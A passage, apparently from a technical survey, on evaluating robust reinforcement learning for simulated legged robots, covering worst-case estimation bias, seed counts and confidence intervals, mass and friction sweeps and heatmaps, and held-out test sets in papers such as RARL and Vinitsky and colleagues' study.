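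The width of the ranges can also change the ranking. In the experiments of Tanabe and colleagues, M2TD3 and domain randomization had nearly equal worst-case returns on HalfCheetah (3,140 and 3,190) when friction varied over the full range. On a smaller range, domain randomization had the higher worst-case return, 6,760 compared with 5,270. This is probably because the worst condition in a narrow range differs little from the average one, so a method that concentrates on it gives up performance for little benefit.

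### Errors in a measured minimum

These worst-case figures all estimate a minimum, which is harder to estimate than a mean. A grid can overestimate the minimum, because the policy may fail between grid points. For example, ten evenly spaced friction values from 0.1 to 3.0 are about 0.32 apart, so a policy that falls only when friction is between 0.5 and 0.7 would pass at all ten.

A grid can miss the true minimum by more when the return changes faster. If the return changes by at most $L$ per unit of the parameter and the cells are a distance $h$ apart, the true minimum is at most $Lh/2$ below the lowest cell's true return. For a slope of 5,000 per unit of friction, the error can be up to about 800. The return of a legged robot can change much faster than this, since a slight change in friction may make the robot fall when it would otherwise have recovered from a stumble. Finer grids soon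 take a lot of computation, since halving the spacing in three dimensions raises the number of cells from 1,000 to 6,859.

Random draws are an alternative with no fixed gaps. If a policy fails in 0.3% of the parameter set, 1,000 independent draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Random sampling therefore puts a statistical bound on the size of an undetected failure region, though it doesn't locate the minimum any more precisely.

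Noise has the opposite effect and makes the measured minimum too low. Suppose that 100 cells all have the same true return, that single episodes scatter around it with a standard deviation of 500, and that the tester averages 20 episodes per cell. Each cell's average is then off by about $500/\sqrt{20} \approx 112$ in a typical case, some cells too high and others too low. Taking the minimum selects the unluckiest cell. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected result is

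$$J - c_K\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $J$ is the true return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between episodes, $n$ the number of episodes per cell, and $c_K$ a constant that grows slowly with the number of cells. It is 1.54 for 10 cells, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Here the measured minimum comes out about 280 below the truth, although the policy has no weak spot at all. CVaR has the same problem in a milder form: the average of the lowest ten cells would be nearly 200 too low. The mean over all cells has no such bias.

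Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analysed the opposite case, in which the highest of several noisy averages overestimates the highest true value. The error matters most when many cells have true scores close to the lowest. If one cell is far worse than the rest, it will have the lowest average despite the noise, and that average is as likely to be too high as too low.

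Re-running the lowest cell with new episodes and reporting only the new average gives an unbiased estimate for that cell. Picking a cell for its low result favors unlucky episodes, but this selection doesn't affect the new ones. A smaller error remains if the cell isn't truly the worst, since its true return is then above the minimum. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reports the equivalent error for maxima, where splitting the data between selection and evaluation gives estimates that tend to be too low.

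A tester worried about having picked the wrong cell can re-run the ten lowest-scoring cells. In the example, running 200 new episodes for each would take as much testing as the whole first pass. If the tester again reported the lowest result, a bias of about 54 would remain.

### Averaging over seeds

Several seeds give several policies, and the order of the calculation then matters. With $J_{s,k}$ for the return of seed $s$ under condition $k$ and $S$ seeds in all,

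$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\min_k J_{s,k} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} J_{s,k}.$$

The left side takes each policy's score under its own worst condition, then averages those scores. The right side averages over seeds under each condition, then takes the lowest average. The two can differ greatly. Suppose each of five policies earns 4,000 under four conditions and 500 under a fifth, and each fails under a different condition. The left side is then 500, because every policy's worst score is 500. The right side is 3,300, because the average is the same under every condition, and this score doesn't show that every policy fails under one of them.

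A deployed robot normally runs a single policy, so the average of the policies' individual minimum scores is usually the relevant measure. Tanabe and colleagues compute it by averaging 30 episodes at each grid point, taking the minimum for each policy, and averaging the minima of ten trained policies. Their graphs instead mark the lowest point of a curve already averaged over seeds.

Taking the minimum for each seed makes the noise problem worse, because each cell's average then rests on fewer episodes. With 1,000 cells that have the same true mean, a standard deviation of 500 across episodes and five episodes per cell, the minimum would be about 725 too low on average. Averaging ten such minima doesn't reduce this bias, since all ten are too low for the same reason. To remove it, the tester has to re-run each policy's worst cell.

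### Seeds and confidence intervals

Once each seed has its own worst-case return, those numbers can go into an ordinary confidence interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook whose verdict on single-seed results is that they are anecdotes, gives the simple version. For scores $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from $n$ seeds, with mean $\bar X$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar X \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

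The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.26 for ten. Going from three seeds to ten makes the interval about 3.5 times narrower if the spread stays the same. $n$ counts only training runs, so testing ten policies for five episodes in each of 1,000 cells produces 50,000 episodes but only ten independent results about the training method.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports measurements from 20 seeds on eight tasks. The interval around the mean was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed it only slightly. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to give similar results.

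Rare failures are the main reason to distrust good results from a few seeds. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learning algorithm that does very badly in about 5% of runs on a small navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no bad ones, and the estimated mean is then too high and the spread too small. In their example, accurate intervals required about 20 runs, and a good estimate of the mean required 30. More generally, if none of ten seeds fails, only failure rates above about 26% can be ruled out with 95% confidence.

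The formula with $t$ assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and such failures break that assumption. Patterson and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap* as the default. It draws $n$ scores at random from the $n$ observed ones, allowing repeats, computes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of those means. It still can't account for a failure that never occurred in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) resamples the runs within each task and combines the tasks. In its tests on 26 video games, these intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game and too narrow with three.

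Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs to detect a general improvement. It is a poor choice as the only score for a robustness claim, because the failures are in the lowest quarter, which it drops. Patterson and colleagues raise the same concern about using it to reduce the number of runs.

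A confidence interval describes the method's mean, and its width shrinks towards zero as seeds accumulate. Someone about to train and deploy a single policy may care more about how much policies differ. For that purpose, Patterson and colleagues suggest a *tolerance interval*, which is meant to contain a stated share of the policies the method would produce, such as 90%. More seeds make the tolerance interval more accurate, but it stays wide if the policies vary widely.

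Large benchmarks also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Five methods form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on five robots with two scores makes 100 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, about five of these would still look significant at the 95% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a correction such as the Bonferroni method, which here would require 99.95% confidence for each comparison.

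## Sweeps over mass and friction

A parameter sweep runs a finished policy at many values of a physical parameter, such as the mass of the robot's torso. Papers on adversarial training often vary two parameters together and show the results as a *heatmap*, a grid with one coloured cell for each combination of values.

### How to make a heatmap

For the Hopper, the usual axes are torso mass and the friction between foot and floor. The tester freezes the policy's network weights, removes the disturbance adversary, and then chooses a list of multipliers for each axis. Eleven multipliers from 0.5 to 1.5 on each axis give a grid of 121 cells.

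For the cell with 1.2 times the mass and 0.7 times the friction, the tester gives the torso a mass of 4.24 kilograms instead of 3.53, multiplies the friction coefficient by 0.7, and runs several episodes from slightly different starting poses. Mass and friction stay constant during each episode. The average return determines the cell's colour. After filling in the grid, the tester repeats the process for policies from other seeds and averages the results cell by cell. The cell where both multipliers are 1 shows the return in the nominal condition.

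In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained five seeds per method, picked four policies saved near the end of each training run, and tested them at 121 combinations of mass and friction. They averaged 160 episodes for each combination, so one heatmap takes 19,360 episodes. That is about 19 million steps if every episode runs its full 1,000 steps, compared with 5 million for training all five seeds. But policies saved late in the same run tend to be very similar, so each average contains only five independent results.

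The axes can be misleading if the tester changes the simulator carelessly. MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind these tasks, stores a body's mass and its resistance to rotation separately, so a script that overwrites only the mass makes the torso heavier but no harder to turn. Packer and colleagues varied the torso's density, which changes both. At a contact, MuJoCo by default uses the larger of the two surfaces' friction coefficients, so making only the floor slicker may change nothing if the foot has the higher coefficient.

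### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues set the pattern for these tests when they introduced RARL. They used five simulated tasks: the Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the HalfCheetah, a three-link swimmer in a viscous fluid, and a pendulum balanced on a cart. The baseline was TRPO, a standard policy-optimisation method that they also used to train both of RARL's policies. It trained with the standard physics, without an adversary or domain randomization. These are the unperturbed returns of the best policy from each method:

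| Task | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* then varied mass and friction one at a time. The mass sweep covered every task except the swimmer, and the friction sweep covered the Hopper, the Walker and the HalfCheetah. For the Hopper and the HalfCheetah, the paper also varied both parameters together and plotted the returns as heatmaps. The baseline's return dropped considerably when friction differed from its training value, while RARL's dropped less. In the heatmaps, RARL had the higher return at most combinations of mass and friction.

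RARL's best HalfCheetah policy was already about 7% ahead in the nominal condition, so part of its lead in the sweeps does not come from handling changed physics better. On the Hopper, the best policies were almost equal in the nominal condition, so the sweep would be a cleaner comparison if it used only those policies. But Pinto and colleagues do not say whether the sweeps cover the best policy or all 50 from each task. Averaged over all 50, RARL had a higher unperturbed return on the Hopper too, and its results varied less between seeds. A heatmap averaged over all the seeds would therefore show RARL ahead partly because more of its training runs succeeded, which is a real advantage but a different one from coping better with a heavy torso.

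The friction sweep is also closer to RARL's training conditions than it appears. Pinto and colleagues found that the Hopper's adversary had learned to push horizontally against the robot's motion while the foot was in the air, and to apply forces that counteracted gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground. Friction depends on how hard the foot presses on the floor, so lifting the foot slightly has much the same effect as a slicker surface. The protagonist had therefore probably trained on something like low friction, though only when the adversary applied these forces and only up to the force cap. RARL's premise predicts this mechanism, but the mechanism gives less reason to expect good results on a heavier torso, because the extra weight acts on a different part of the body.

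The baseline is ordinary training on one fixed body, which does not reward a policy for handling any other body. A method could therefore beat this baseline and still be a poor way to prepare for changed mass. Pinto and colleagues mention EPOpt, an earlier method that draws masses and frictions at random and trains on the worst cases, but they do not compare RARL with it. Their sweeps are evidence that training against forces can be better than no preparation, but not that it is better than training directly on varied masses and frictions.

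### How later papers used the test

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, introduced ROLAH, which keeps ten adversaries and trains the policy against the three that currently lower its return the most. They swept mass and friction together on three robots. On the Hopper, ROLAH's return fell more slowly than the other methods' as the physics moved away from the training values, and it fell about equally in both directions.

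Another successor to RARL is QARL, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). Its adversary starts by acting almost at random and gradually gets better at choosing harmful forces. The paper extended the sweeps to 15 tasks and reported results relative to SAC, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm trained without an adversary. In the sweeps, QARL scored 48.7% above SAC and RARL scored 10.1% above it. On performance, which the paper lists separately from robustness, QARL was 4.2% ahead of SAC but RARL was 5.7% behind. The paper attributes such losses to strong adversarial forces that hinder learning.

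Liu and colleagues' method, A2P, mixes an adversary's commands into the policy's and adjusts the adversary's share during training. Its heatmaps were better than those of SAC and of a version of A2P with a fixed share on all four robots they tested.

The most recent examples come from one research group. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) modifies QARL by training with five critics instead of two. A critic is a network that estimates future return and guides the policy's updates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, which weakens the adversary when the robot is close to losing control and penalises disagreement between two critics. Both papers run a sweep without the adversary after every five training iterations and report the average return over all parameter combinations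 as the "robustness metric". They also show heatmaps for the final policies.

| Method | Year | Tasks in the sweeps | Parameters | Seeds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 2017 | 4 | Mass, friction | 50 |
| ROLAH | 2023 | 3 | Mass, friction | 10 |
| QARL | 2023 | 15 | Properties such as mass and friction | 10 |
| A2P | 2024 | 4 | Mass, friction | 5 |
| UACER | 2025 | 4 | Properties such as mass and friction | 5 |
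| RACER | 2026 | 4 | Friction, body mass, joint damping | 5 |

The number of seeds has fallen by a factor of ten since 2017. If all five seeds of a method do well, that rules out only failure rates above about 45% at 95% confidence. The ranges are also hard to compare because the papers on RARL, UACER and RACER show them only on plot axes.

None of the papers in the table compares its method with domain randomization. One reason to leave it out is that it needs a list of parameters and ranges, which adversarial training is supposed to make unnecessary. But anyone who runs a sweep already has such a list and would still want to know which method works better. In the RRLS tests described earlier, domain randomization over the tested ranges had a much higher average return than RARL on both the Ant and the Hopper.

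Wu and colleagues report that UACER had the best sweep results on all four tasks. They take the heatmaps as indirect evidence that UACER adapts to varied physics in general rather than overfitting to particular dynamics. The heatmaps are evidence against overfitting to the exact nominal values of the parameters they varied, but not against overfitting to the values of parameters that stayed nominal in every cell.

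These sweeps also influenced the methods' settings. For UACER, Wu and colleagues tried between two and ten critics, measured robustness on two of the four tasks, and chose five to balance robustness against compute. For RACER, Wu and colleagues ran the final sweep with five strengths of the penalty on disagreement between critics. The strength they use, 0.0001, had the highest average on every task. The policies never trained with the changed masses, but a sweep that helped choose the settings is not fully held out. The effect may be small with so few options, but it favours the new method, since the older ones kept their published settings.

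### What a sweep shows well

A sweep shows where a policy starts to fail and how abruptly. Suppose two policies both have an average return of 2,500 over a range of torso masses. One loses return steadily as the torso gets heavier, while the other earns 3,600 up to 1.3 times the nominal mass, but beyond that the robot falls over within a second. Someone who knows that the real robot's mass is within 10% of the simulated one would choose the second policy, but would have no reason to prefer it from the average alone.

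Heatmaps also show failures that occur only when mass and friction change together. A Hopper may cope with a heavy torso on a normal floor and with a light torso on a slick one, but slip with a heavy torso on a slick floor, because the extra weight requires a harder push. This failure appears as a dark corner in a heatmap, but two separate sweeps, each holding the other parameter at its nominal value, would miss it.

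The test is also repeatable. Each perturbation is a pair of numbers, so two laboratories can run the same test if they use the same simulator and change mass and friction in the same way. By contrast, a learned adversary depends on its training run, and a weak one can make any policy look robust.

### What a sweep leaves out

Mass and friction in each cell stay constant throughout an episode. A policy that walks safely on a uniformly slick floor may still fall when one foot lands on a patch of ice, because it has no time to adopt a suitable gait. A learned adversary can also time a disturbance for the worst moment, such as the instant before landing, which a sweep over constant values doesn't test. For this reason, the papers on RARL, ROLAH, QARL, UACER and RACER also test their policies against newly trained adversaries.

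A sweep over mass and friction covers only a small part of what can differ between a simulator and a robot. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters for a single robot arm, and a heatmap of two of them would hold the other 93 at their nominal values. Adding axes quickly becomes impractical because a grid over five parameters, with eleven values each, needs 161,051 cells.

Some differences between simulation and reality do not correspond to any physical parameter. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) makes trained policies more robust by adding a planner. At every step, the planner simulates possible futures with a learned model, shifts each predicted state in a harmful direction, and looks for commands that still work. This improved the Hopper's returns under changed torso mass and friction. But the planner took about 90 milliseconds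 to choose each command on a fast graphics card, even at half the planning depth of the main experiments, and the Hopper needs a command every 8 milliseconds. The sweep does not show the effect of this delay because simulated time stops while the planner computes.

Heatmap colours also don't show how much the results vary between seeds. A cell with an average return of 2,000 looks the same whether all ten seeds earned about 2,000 or five earned 4,000 and the other five fell immediately. Dong and colleagues address this by plotting the distribution of returns alongside their heatmaps. ROLAH's returns were concentrated at the high end, without the extremely low values that other methods sometimes had.

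RACER's returns on Hopper-Stand, where the Hopper only has to stand up and stay up, varied widely between seeds. Without the penalty on disagreement between critics, the return averaged 93 over the sweep, with a standard deviation of 131 between seeds. With the penalty strength used in RACER, it averaged 132, with a standard deviation of 144. Because returns in this task cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that one or two seeds learned to stand while the others mostly failed. The improvement of 39 has a standard error of about 87, so it could easily be due to chance. The penalty's effect was also less than two standard errors on the other three tasks.

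Line plots can show the spread as a shaded band, but papers define the band differently. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shades one standard error over five runs, the RACER paper one standard deviation over five seeds, and the UACER paper a 95% confidence interval. For five seeds with a standard deviation of 100, the band would extend about 45 either side of the average under the first definition, 100 under the second and about 124 under the third. The same data can look almost three times as precise in one paper as in another.

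Finally, a heatmap shows how the policy performs at only one point in training. On Hopper-Hop, where the robot must hop forward, Wu and colleagues measured how much the average over the sweep dropped between consecutive tests, five iterations apart. The average drop was 28% for UACER and between 30% and 36% for the other methods, so stopping slightly earlier or later could have produced a noticeably different heatmap.

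### Axes, ranges and colour scales

A sweep over a parameter that hardly affects the task makes every policy look robust. Pinto and colleagues left out the swimmer because changes in mass or friction had little effect on it. The QARL paper instead modified its pendulum task, giving the pole a mass of 0.1 rather than the default of zero so that there was a mass to vary.

Authors who choose their own axes can pick the ones on which their method does best. Herremans and colleagues avoided this by reusing Pinto and colleagues' torso mass and friction axes for the Hopper. This is a sensible precaution, but the test is not fully held out, because they tuned the method on some measure of robustness. They enlarged the planner's harmful shifts and adjusted a related threshold until robustness stopped improving. Reusing the same axes for years also lets researchers know in advance which test a new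 method has to pass.

The range of a sweep matters as much as the parameter being varied. Every method does well if the range is too narrow, while a range that is too wide fills much of the grid with conditions that defeat every method, diluting the differences elsewhere. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports such a region in its pendulum task, where a heavy cart made most methods fail and the paper's own method declined as well. The range also need not be symmetric around the nominal value. A grid from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal mass gives equal weight to halving the mass and adding half, but a robot that will carry cargo is much more likely to be too heavy than too light.

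A colour scale can exaggerate small differences. If one policy earns 3,000 in every cell and another earns 2,700, their heatmaps look nearly the same on a scale from 0 to 4,000, but their colours fall near opposite ends of a scale from 2,600 to 3,100. Scales that run from blue to red, as in Dong and colleagues' heatmaps, add an apparent boundary in the middle, where a small change in return can look like the difference between failure and success. If each panel has its own scale, readers cannot compare the panels by colour.

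Liu and colleagues' rule that more dark cells mean greater robustness depends on the return at which cells turn dark. If that threshold is 3,000, a policy that earns 3,100 everywhere has a completely dark grid. A policy that earns 3,500 in half the cells and 2,900 in the rest has half as many dark cells, although its average is higher. Printing each cell's return and its spread between seeds removes most of these problems.

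### Rewards for staying upright

A timid policy can look robust if the reward pays for staying upright. With the Hopper's one point per step for not falling, and leaving out the small torque penalty, the return is

$$\text{return} \approx \text{steps before falling} \times (1 + \text{average speed}).$$

A Hopper that shuffles along at 0.5 metres per second for the full eight seconds could earn a return of 1,500. One that hops at 2.6 metres per second and falls after 3.3 seconds could earn the same return, so a heatmap of returns would show both in the same colour.

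A Hopper policy that hops at 2.6 metres per second for a full episode earns 3,600 in the nominal cell, but only 900 in a low-friction cell if it falls after two seconds. A policy that stands still earns 1,000 in both cells, provided it can stay balanced. It never does the task, yet its heatmap is a single colour, it retains 100% of its nominal return, and its worst case is better than the hopping policy's.

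Adversarial training can push policies in this direction. A fall ends the episode, so the protagonist loses all the reward it could still have earned, including the points for staying upright. Knocking the robot over early is therefore one of the adversary's most effective attacks, and a slower, steadier gait is a natural defence. Dong and colleagues warn more generally that an overly capable adversary can make a policy too cautious, because the policy gives up performance in realistic conditions to prepare for unlikely ones.

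Results from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared a strong adversary, which had a 20% share of each command, with a weak one, which had a 1% share. The strong adversary clearly lowered the unperturbed return on the Hopper and the HalfCheetah, but in most tasks it improved the return at changed masses relative to the return at the standard mass. A heatmap of relative returns would make the strong adversary look better, but a heatmap of absolute returns might not. Return alone cannot confirm that the Hopper had become timid, since a fast but clumsy policy could also have a lower nominal return.

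The HalfCheetah gets no reward for staying upright, so a policy that stands still earns nothing. Pinto and colleagues' HalfCheetah heatmap therefore doesn't have this problem, unlike their Hopper heatmap. In the QARL paper's maze task, a four-legged robot's reward is its uprightness multiplied by a term that grows as the robot approaches the goal. The paper included uprightness because it made walking more stable, but a robot standing still and perfectly upright five metres from the goal earns about 37% of the maximum reward at each step.

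Two of the four tasks in the RACER paper, Hopper-Stand and Cartpole-Balance, only require keeping the robot or pole upright. The UACER paper used Hopper-Hop and a task in which the robot has to swing a pole up from below. A high return on Hopper-Stand under changed mass shows that the robot can still stand, but not whether it can still move forward.

To detect policies that avoid falling by barely moving, a tester can report the distance travelled and the share of episodes that end in a fall alongside the return. Packer and colleagues measure the share of episodes in which the Hopper covers 20 metres, so a policy that stands still scores zero. A tester can also mark every cell in which the policy's return is below the 1,000 points available for standing still.

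## Purpose-built held-out tests

The sweeps for UACER and RACER reused conditions already used in choosing the methods' settings. A tester can avoid this by dividing the perturbations, before training begins, into a *validation set* for comparing settings such as learning rates and a *test set* that stays unused until the settings are final. Researchers have long divided data this way in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples.

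### Choosing settings against a learning adversary

A high training return may only mean that the adversary was weak. Suppose the adversary's learning rate is too low in one run and about right in another. The first protagonist finishes training with a return of 3,400 because its adversary's pushes were feeble, and the second finishes with 2,300 because its adversary's pushes were well aimed. When both are tested with changed friction, the first gets a return of 1,200 and the second 2,000. Choosing by training return would keep the policy that does worse when friction changes. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a low training return is just as ambiguous, since the adversary may be strong or the protagonist weak.

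The adversary's strength is a setting that affects which tests a policy passes. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against perturbations of one fixed size were robust at that size but much less so at considerably smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size at random during training gave robustness over a wider range. A validation set with only one size of perturbation would therefore favour policies that specialise in that size.

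A validation score overstates how good the winning settings are, because they suit the validation conditions in particular and may have won partly by luck. A test score is inflated in the same way if anyone uses the test set to pick a winner. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first kept the policies with good unperturbed returns, then discarded those that did badly against 40 learned attackers. It ran the full set of attacks on the remaining policies and reported the one that did best under attack. Each attacker is trained separately against each policy, so a policy can also score best because its attackers happened to learn badly.

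### The Hopper results

In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues used a validation set and a test set for the Hopper, the HalfCheetah and the Ant. They trained policies with PPO against no adversary or against one, three or five of the torque-altering adversaries described earlier. Every method had the same total amount of training, so each of five adversaries got about a fifth as much as a single adversary did. They trained another group of policies with domain randomization over the validation ranges.

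For the Hopper, they compared six combinations of settings per method, training each once with seed 0. They then used seeds 0 to 9 for the combination with the highest mean validation return. Counting seed 0 in both stages makes the chosen settings look slightly better than they are. If all six combinations were equally good and policies varied with a standard deviation of 600, the best of six would score about 760 points above average by luck. That would add roughly 76 points to the validation score averaged over ten seeds.

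The two friction factors in the eight Hopper tests, 0.7 and 1.3, are the ends of the validation range. Only their assignment to separate surfaces (the floor, torso, thigh, lower leg and foot) was new. These are the mean returns, with the change from training without an adversary:

| Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 472 |
| One adversary | 1,094 (−7%) | 913 (+93%) |
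| Three adversaries | 2,039 (+73%) | 1,598 (+238%) |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 (+71%) | 1,565 (+231%) |
| Domain randomization | 2,662 (+125%) | 1,636 (+246%) |

A single adversary looks slightly harmful on the validation set and very helpful on the test set. The percentage gain exaggerates the benefit, because policies trained without an adversary scored so low on the test set that adding 441 points nearly doubled the average return, to 913. That is still less than a Hopper would earn by standing still for a full episode.

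For the Hopper, the separate tests do not support Vinitsky and colleagues' description of training with three adversaries and domain randomization as comparable, although the two approaches are almost tied on the test set.

### Eight tests that behave like two

The appendix to the study lists a return for every test. The Hopper's fall into two groups, and within each group a method's returns hardly differ:

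| Training | Tests A, B, D, F, G | Tests C, E, H |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 410–430 | 550–560 |
| One adversary | 1,140–1,200 | 490–500 |
| Three adversaries | 2,080–2,240 | 600–610 |
| Five adversaries | 2,090–2,200 | 580–600 |
| Domain randomization | 1,560–1,650 | 1,660–1,710 |

Policies trained with three adversaries do very well in five of the eight tests and almost as badly as the untreated policies in the other three. Domain randomization gives a middling return in all eight. The single adversary's apparent 93% gain also comes entirely from those five tests, where the mean return rises from 420 to 1,166. In the other three, it falls from 557 to 497.

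The near-tie depends on how many tests are in each group. Three adversaries lead domain randomization by about 580 points in one group and trail it by about 1,080 in the other. Domain randomization is ahead overall when the second group makes up more than about 35% of the tests, and here it makes up 37.5%. With six tests in the first group and two in the second, three adversaries would have led by about 170 points. The worst-case return is about 1,560 for domain randomization and 600 for three adversaries, whatever the proportions.

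The same grouping reduces how much evidence the tests provide about other conditions. If results within a group are identical and the two groups are independent, the average over all eight has the same variance as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(5/8)^2 + (3/8)^2} \approx 1.9$$

independent tests. Adding a ninth test that duplicated one of the others would not help. Nor do more episodes or seeds, which reduce the uncertainty about each condition without adding any new conditions.

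The appendix also lists which surfaces had high friction in each test, and the foot's friction nearly explains which tests had poor returns. The foot has high friction in tests C, E and G, while returns are poor in C, E and H. The last rows of the results tables are in the order F, H, G, which suggests that someone swapped the labels G and H. If so, policies trained against several adversaries do well whenever the foot has low friction and badly whenever it has high friction.

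The Ant's results offer a separate check. As printed, its returns are poor in tests A, C, F and H. Swapping the same two labels, G and H, makes them poor in A, C, F and G, which are exactly the tests that give high friction to some part of the back left leg. The same swap therefore makes the pattern exact for both robots. It is less clear why that leg should matter for every training method, since the Ant is symmetric. The division of the Hopper tests into two groups does not depend on the labels.

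The foot probably matters because MuJoCo by default gives a contact the larger of the two friction coefficients. If the Hopper's foot has a much higher coefficient than the floor, changing the floor's coefficient makes no difference. The torso, thigh and lower leg rarely touch anything before a fall, so the eight tests would then amount to one Hopper with 30% less friction than normal and another with 30% more. Both are very close to conditions on the edge of the validation grid. The test set would still be formally held out, but it would contain almost nothing new for domain randomization.

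A tester can look for this problem before running any tests by computing the friction at each contact, or afterwards by checking whether policies that do well in one test always do well in another.

### HalfCheetah and Ant

For these two robots, the validation set covered 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal torso mass and 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal friction, so every validation condition had less friction than the nominal simulator. The eight tests again used the two extreme friction values on different surfaces.

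| Training | HalfCheetah, validation | HalfCheetah, test | Ant, validation | Ant, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 5,659 | 5,592 | 6,336 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 5,593 | 5,664 | 6,349 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 5,912 | 6,046 | 6,432 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 6,323 | 6,406 | 6,438 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 3,864 | 3,656 | 6,743 | 3,613 |

On the HalfCheetah, using one adversary barely changed the test return, while using five raised it by about 800, or 15%. The appendix gives standard deviations of around 1,000 for most of the individual tests with five adversaries. If these describe differences between the ten seeds, the gain is roughly two standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

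Policies trained with domain randomization did much worse than policies given no preparation, even on the conditions they had trained on. Vinitsky and colleagues found that they had learned to do well at the lowest frictions at the expense of the rest. They suspected the training objective, which rewards a high average and so allows such trade-offs. But a policy that maximised the average would score at least as high on average over those conditions as any other policy, so training must have failed to maximise it. They conclude that optimisation difficulties are partly to blame. When they changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on the HalfCheetah. The poor result with the original range is evidence that a badly chosen range can ruin training, but not that domain randomization generally does worse than training against adversaries.

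The Ant's average again combines two very different outcomes. In four tests, all methods have returns between 5,220 and 6,150, and in the other four, all have returns below 1,400. Untreated policies average 2,908, but each of their returns is either below 800 or above 5,200. One adversary adds about 300 points over no adversary in each group. Domain randomization has the highest return in all eight tests.

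The Ant results also show why the population size should be chosen using a validation set. Vinitsky and colleagues write that training against three "and/or" five adversaries beats training against one on every robot, which lets a reader pick the better population size after seeing the test results. On the Ant, five adversaries narrowly beat three in validation return, by 6,438 to 6,432, but training against five gives a test return of 3,203, compared with 3,206 for a single adversary. Choosing the population size by validation return therefore removes the advantage of a population on this robot.

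For the Hopper, they also varied the number of adversaries up to eleven, the most their computers' memory allowed. Test returns rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined, perhaps because each adversary got less training. The experiment is useful, but choosing three adversaries based on these returns would be tuning on the test set. In this case, the validation results also support three, with 2,039 for three adversaries and 2,021 for five.

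### The disagreement with RARL's heatmaps

In Pinto and colleagues' heatmaps, a single adversary improved the Hopper's returns at most combinations of mass and friction. In Vinitsky and colleagues' heatmap of their validation grid, a single adversary had little effect or slightly reduced returns. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the adversary's design explains the difference. Pinto and colleagues chose by hand where on the body the forces would act, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries could only alter the torques at the joints.

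This is plausible, because a force on the foot can imitate a change in friction more directly than a change in torque can. In RRLS, RARL had better worst-case scores on the Ant and the Hopper than NR-MDP, whose adversary alters commands. This is only weak evidence for it, because RARL's adversaries there could also set physical parameters.

Differences in training could also explain the results. Pinto and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, TRPO, and held one network fixed while training the other, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues updated all their networks after every batch of episodes. Testing the conjecture would require training both kinds of adversary with the same code and running the policies on the same held-out conditions. If the conjecture is correct, part of RARL's success comes from the designers' knowledge of where the Hopper was vulnerable, and the method needs more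 advance knowledge of likely errors than its premise suggests.

### Training on three bodies and testing on three others

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, built held-out sets for nine simulated tasks. Their robust policies collected experience only in the nominal simulator, but at each learning step the algorithm also computed the next state under three versions of the body and used the one with the lowest estimated future return. A "soft-robust" variant used the average of the three instead. Neither method used a learned disturbance adversary. The team trained each method five times and tested the policies on three further versions of the body not used in training.

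| Task | Parameter | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum Swingup | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Walker Run | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Hopper Hop | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cartpole Swingup | Pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |

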